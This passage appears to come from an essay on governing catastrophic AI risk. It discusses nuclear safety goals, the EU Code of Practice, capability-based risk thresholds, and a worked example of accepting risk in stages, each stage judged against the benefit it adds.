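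*Radical Optionality* makes a related proposal that avoids this difficulty. Governments take a long time to build institutions that can oversee AI, so the paper recommends starting now, whether people are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. These institutions would be useful under every rule in this section. For example, a government that wants to require a bound needs staff who can tell a good one from a bad one.

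### What regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have set limits on catastrophic risk for decades. In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. The Commission compares this limit with the mean estimate of the risk, not with an upper bound. But it expects analysts to examine the range of uncertainty and its causes.

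A mean can be quite cautious when the estimates range widely. If the yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 3,000, which is more than 30 times the middle value. So the nuclear example supports using the mean if people include the high estimates. The example is a weaker guide for AI, because engineers can estimate much of a reactor's risk from tested components and known physics.

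Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it promise to decide how much *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, they consider acceptable. They can continue to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks meet that standard. If the risks are too high, or soon will be, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

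For the main risks, a company has to set measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. In the running example, if earlier assessments had understated risks by up to a factor of three, a company could allow for this by lowering the highest estimate it accepts from 10 percent to 3.3 percent.

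These promises include much of what a well-founded bound requires. Before selling a model, the company has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision. But the *Code of Practice* doesn't require a numerical bound on catastrophe. An estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high". These rules also don't tie the acceptable level of risk to the benefits.

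The companies also choose that level themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they have to choose in advance, so that they can't relax the standard just before a release. The earlier advice to write down a threshold before seeing the estimates serves the same purpose. But a company can still choose a lenient standard at the start.

Verbal ratings are hard to compare with a break-even probability because people use the same words for very different risks. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic. In the running example, the decision is to refuse at 15 percent and to go ahead at 0.015 percent. When a developer calls a risk "low",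 outsiders can't tell which of these figures it means, or whether it has a number in mind.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommend that companies state how much risk would be too much, use that figure to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen would exceed its limit, and test for that ability before every release. They think the figure should have a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

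Testing for dangerous capabilities is more practical than asking for a probability of extinction, because testers can observe what a model does. It also makes the company's tolerance for risk visible. But somebody still has to judge how much a given capability raises the risk, and that judgment can be wrong by a large factor. A model that passes the test lacks the capability, as far as the testers can tell, but the risk may still exceed the company's limit.

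### Accepting the risk in stages

People could decide whether to accept the risk of advanced AI one step at a time, requiring an upper bound on only the risk that each step adds. The *Code of Practice* lists a form of this as an example of a safeguard. A company can first give a model only to vetted users, then expand access as it learns how people use it, and withhold the files that would let anyone run a copy.

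In the running example, suppose people can develop AI in three stages that bring the total gain to 0.2, then 0.5, then 1. A catastrophe at any stage leaves them at −9. Before each stage, they decide whether to continue or to stop and keep the gain they already have. The highest acceptable risk for a stage is the extra gain it would bring divided by the difference between the total gain after it and −9.

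| Stage | Gain if people stop here | Extra gain | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2/9.2 = 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3/9.5 = 3.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5/10 = 5% |

If every stage carried its highest acceptable risk, the chance of surviving all three would be 0.978 × 0.968 × 0.95, or 90 percent. The limits therefore divide the original 10 percent among the stages according to the benefit each adds. For example, a new model that improved the total only from 0.5 to 0.52 would justify a risk of at most 0.2 percent.

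Deciding stage by stage has clear advantages over a single verdict. People can benefit from safer systems without first proving anything about superintelligence, and they can stop after stage 2 if nobody can bound the risk of stage 3. A company also can't justify the risk of a slightly better chatbot by citing a future cure for cancer.

However, a stage can be worth more than its own benefits if people learn from it how to make the next one safe. Stage 1 might then justify a risk above 2.2 percent. Companies could exploit this by describing any dangerous experiment as preparation for something better, so they should have to say what they expect to learn and how it would change the next decision.

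The limits also assume that people can stop. Once a company has published a model's files, it can't recall the copies. Once hospitals and armies depend on a system, governments may find it too expensive to switch off. If stage 2 made stage 3 unavoidable, people would have to judge the two together, using a bound that covers both and a combined limit of 0.8/10, or 8 percent. If they approved stage 2 alone because its risk was only 1 percent, they might commit themselves to a stage 3 risk of 20 percent that nobody had accepted.

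It is also not obvious how to measure the risk that a step adds. A company might compare its model with those already available and conclude that one more makes almost no difference. The *Code of Practice* exempts a model from the security commitment on similar grounds if anyone can already download a more capable one. That is sensible for a single model, since thieves would gain little by stealing it. But suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each adds half a percentage point to the total risk. Every company could meet a limit of 1 percentage point on added risk while the total rose by 5 points. Staged acceptance therefore needs somebody to keep a running total for all the companies and to refuse the next step when that total reaches the limit, even if the step looks small.
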